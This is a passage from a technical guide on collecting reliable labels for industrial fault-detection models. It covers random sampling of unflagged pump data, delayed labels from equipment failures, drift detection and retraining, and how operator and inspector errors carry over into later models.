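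Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged windows look suspicious and contain 15 of the 20 hidden faults. The engineer checks a random 500 of these and a random 500 of the other 8,624. On average, this finds about eight faults that the developer can use as new training examples, compared with about two if the engineer had checked 1,000 windows chosen at random from all the unflagged ones.

The estimate of recall improves less. A fault found in the suspicious group counts as two, but one found in the other group counts as about 17, so a single chance find there can nearly double the estimated total. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 13 faults to 10.

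The method works only if every window has some chance of being selected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), a general AI preprint, makes this point about software that selects which actions to try and learns only from those. If it rates an action too low to try, it never observes the outcome that would correct the rating.

The utility also has to know how likely each case was to be chosen for review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the person choosing had information that the data don't contain. A technician who inspects a pump because it sounds odd may well find a fault, but nobody can calculate how likely the technician was to choose that pump. Software should therefore draw the sample, and the utility should record the technician's finds separately.

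US water utilities already have to do a check of this kind on their pipes. They must validate a subset of the service lines recorded as not containing lead, unless the state grants a waiver (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2024). In a draft guide, the EPA (2026) gives the example of a utility that picks 20% of its lines at random and inspects each at two points. Under guidance from August 2026, utilities also choose replacement sites at random, so that they don't substitute whichever pipe is easiest to reach (EPA, 2026). Pipes are easier to validate than pumps in one respect, because their material doesn't change after an inspection, whereas a healthy pump can fail the following week.

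When the Indian pilot tested its detector for trees too close to power lines, field staff labelled both the pictures that the model flagged and those it did not. They labelled 3,298 pictures, 671 as risky and 2,627 as safe, and experts reviewed the labels. The model missed 44 of the risky pictures (6.56%), which the utility would not have known about if it had labelled only the flagged ones.

The miss rate on earlier validation pictures was much higher, at 21.84%. The field pictures may have been easier, or the staff may have seen the model's answer before giving their own. The paper doesn't say which, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the model performs better in the field.

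### Later failures as delayed labels

Some missed faults come to light when equipment fails. If a pump seizes on Thursday and the technician finds a worn bearing, an engineer can use the stored readings to relabel the windows as faulty from Monday, when the vibration began to rise. This takes far less work than searching thousands of windows labelled healthy.

These delayed labels miss some jams, because debris may wash out of an impeller before anyone notices. The delay also means that the most recent month's data always make the pumps look healthier than they were. The utility could treat unflagged windows as "not yet known" for, say, 60 days before using them as examples of normal operation. When a crew replaces a bearing after an alarm, the pump doesn't fail, so the utility learns whether the alarm was right only if somebody examines the old bearing.

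Failures can be hard to connect with inspections, as the Indian pilot shows. The researchers did not use the causes that operators had entered for power interruptions, because these might be wrong. Interruptions across the five lines averaged 298 a month before the survey, then fell to 180 in August 2026 and rose to 334 in September. The utility had repaired only 84 of the 1,222 defects found, and weather or other equipment failures could also have changed the totals. The researchers concluded that they couldn't attribute any improvement in reliability to the system. To use an interruption as a label, somebody would have to record which component failed and on which pole.

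Other measurements can supply labels before a rail breaks. The MTA also runs track geometry cars, which collect data separately from the smartphones. Comparing the two datasets could reveal defects that the smartphone system missed.

### Drift, retraining and renewed approval

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), which covers failure prediction in IT systems, describes retraining on a fixed schedule as the most common approach and compares it with retraining when software detects drift. A supervised drift detector uses true labels to check whether the model's error rate has risen. An unsupervised detector needs no labels and checks for other changes, such as a shift in the distribution of the input readings.

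Operator feedback is a poor source of labels for supervised drift detection. Suppose drift lowers the pump model's recall from 90% to 60%. Over the next 10,000 windows, operators confirm 120 faults instead of 180, but recall measured from their feedback is still 100% because they review only the windows the model flags. The maintenance manager might conclude that the pumps have become more reliable. Random checks and later failures would reveal the problem.

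An unsupervised detector can respond to a change in the data within days, but it doesn't measure whether the change makes the model's predictions worse. Longer pumping hours in a dry summer may trigger it without affecting the predictions. It may also miss a new kind of bearing that fails with less vibration, because the readings still look ordinary.

After a drift warning, an engineer should check the sensors first, because a model retrained on readings from a loose vibration sensor would learn to classify them as normal. If the change is real, engineers label a new set of windows that includes alarms, random unflagged windows and any recent breakdowns. They may also have to relabel older data, for example if a new pump has a different normal vibration level.

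The developer then trains a new version on the old and new data, holding back some of the new breakdowns for testing. The developer should test both the old and new versions on the held-back breakdowns and the old test set, and report results for rare conditions separately.

*Physical AI* (2026), a work on robotics, sensibly holds that a feedback loop has not worked if the new version improves only on the kind of data the loop collected, or if it raises average success at the expense of safety. By that standard, a new pump model should not replace the old one if it raises fewer false alarms but misses two jams that the old one caught.

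The new version then needs its own approval and preferably another silent trial. The utility should keep the old version ready in case the new one performs badly.

Some corrections don't involve retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) proposes letting quality engineers correct specific mistakes by editing the detector's stored examples of normal items. These edits take effect at once, even when they are wrong. An operator who adds data from a failing bearing to the normal examples could suppress the next alarm for the same fault, so these edits need version numbers and tests too.

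### How mistakes enter the next model

If operators wrongly dismiss 15% of the 180 true alarms, 27 faults receive the label "normal". With the 20 that the model missed, 47 of the 200 faulty windows are mislabelled. Measured precision falls from 48% to 41%, and the developer may respond by raising the alarm threshold, which makes the model miss more faults. Dismissals are also unlikely to be random. Operators may stop checking a pump that often raises false alarms, and the next model will learn to ignore that pump's real faults.

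Field inspections can produce wrong verdicts too. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that inspectors may record electricity thieves as honest customers because of bribes or threats, or because the theft was too well hidden.

The model can also influence the verdict. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes an inspection tool that lets inspectors add defect outlines drawn by the AI to the set of labels once they have accepted them. The tool was in early trials, and its developers had not yet measured its effect on the consistency of inspections. The software in Wiggerthale and Reich's preprint goes further by using the model's label if the model suggests a defect and the expert does nothing. An expert who was looking elsewhere therefore produces the same record as one who agreed.

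In the Indian pilot, crews photograph each repair, and the system itself checks the photograph to determine whether the defect is fixed. If it misses a branch that still touches the line, it closes the case. A developer who later used closed cases as labels would then train a model on that mistake.

San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), a Californian utility, built detection models from damage that qualified electrical workers had identified, then used the models for quality checks on its drone inspections. According to T&D World's *SDG&E Expands Drone Program to Detect Damage*, workers also validate the results to improve the models. The quality checks can catch damage that one inspector overlooked but others usually report. They are less likely to catch a type of damage that all inspectors tend to miss, because the training labels would rarely include it.

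A utility can limit these problems by storing some background with every verdict:

- who gave it, and when
- whether that person had already seen the model's flag, score or explanation
- what evidence they used, such as opening the pump or only looking at the screen
- how the software chose the case, with what probability, and which model version was running
- whether anyone confirmed the verdict later.

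*When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) proposes a similar record for data used to detect malicious software in computer memory. The record has separate entries for "clean", "compromised", "disputed" and "unverified", to keep people from mistaking unchecked cases for clean ones. Its authors have not yet filled in such a record for a dataset, so the proposal is untested.

With this record, the developer can keep verdicts based only on the screen out of the test set and treat an operator's silence as "unverified". The record can't correct a wrong verdict, but it can help the developer choose which verdicts to recheck. In the pump example, operators dismissed 223 alarms, 27 of them wrongly. An engineer who rechecks a random 50, without seeing the operators' reasons, would find about six real faults in just over eight hours. Randomly checking unflagged windows took 167 hours and found only two faults,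 so a utility with little time should start with the dismissed alarms. It still needs to check some unflagged windows, because rechecking dismissed alarms can't find the 20 faults that never raised one.
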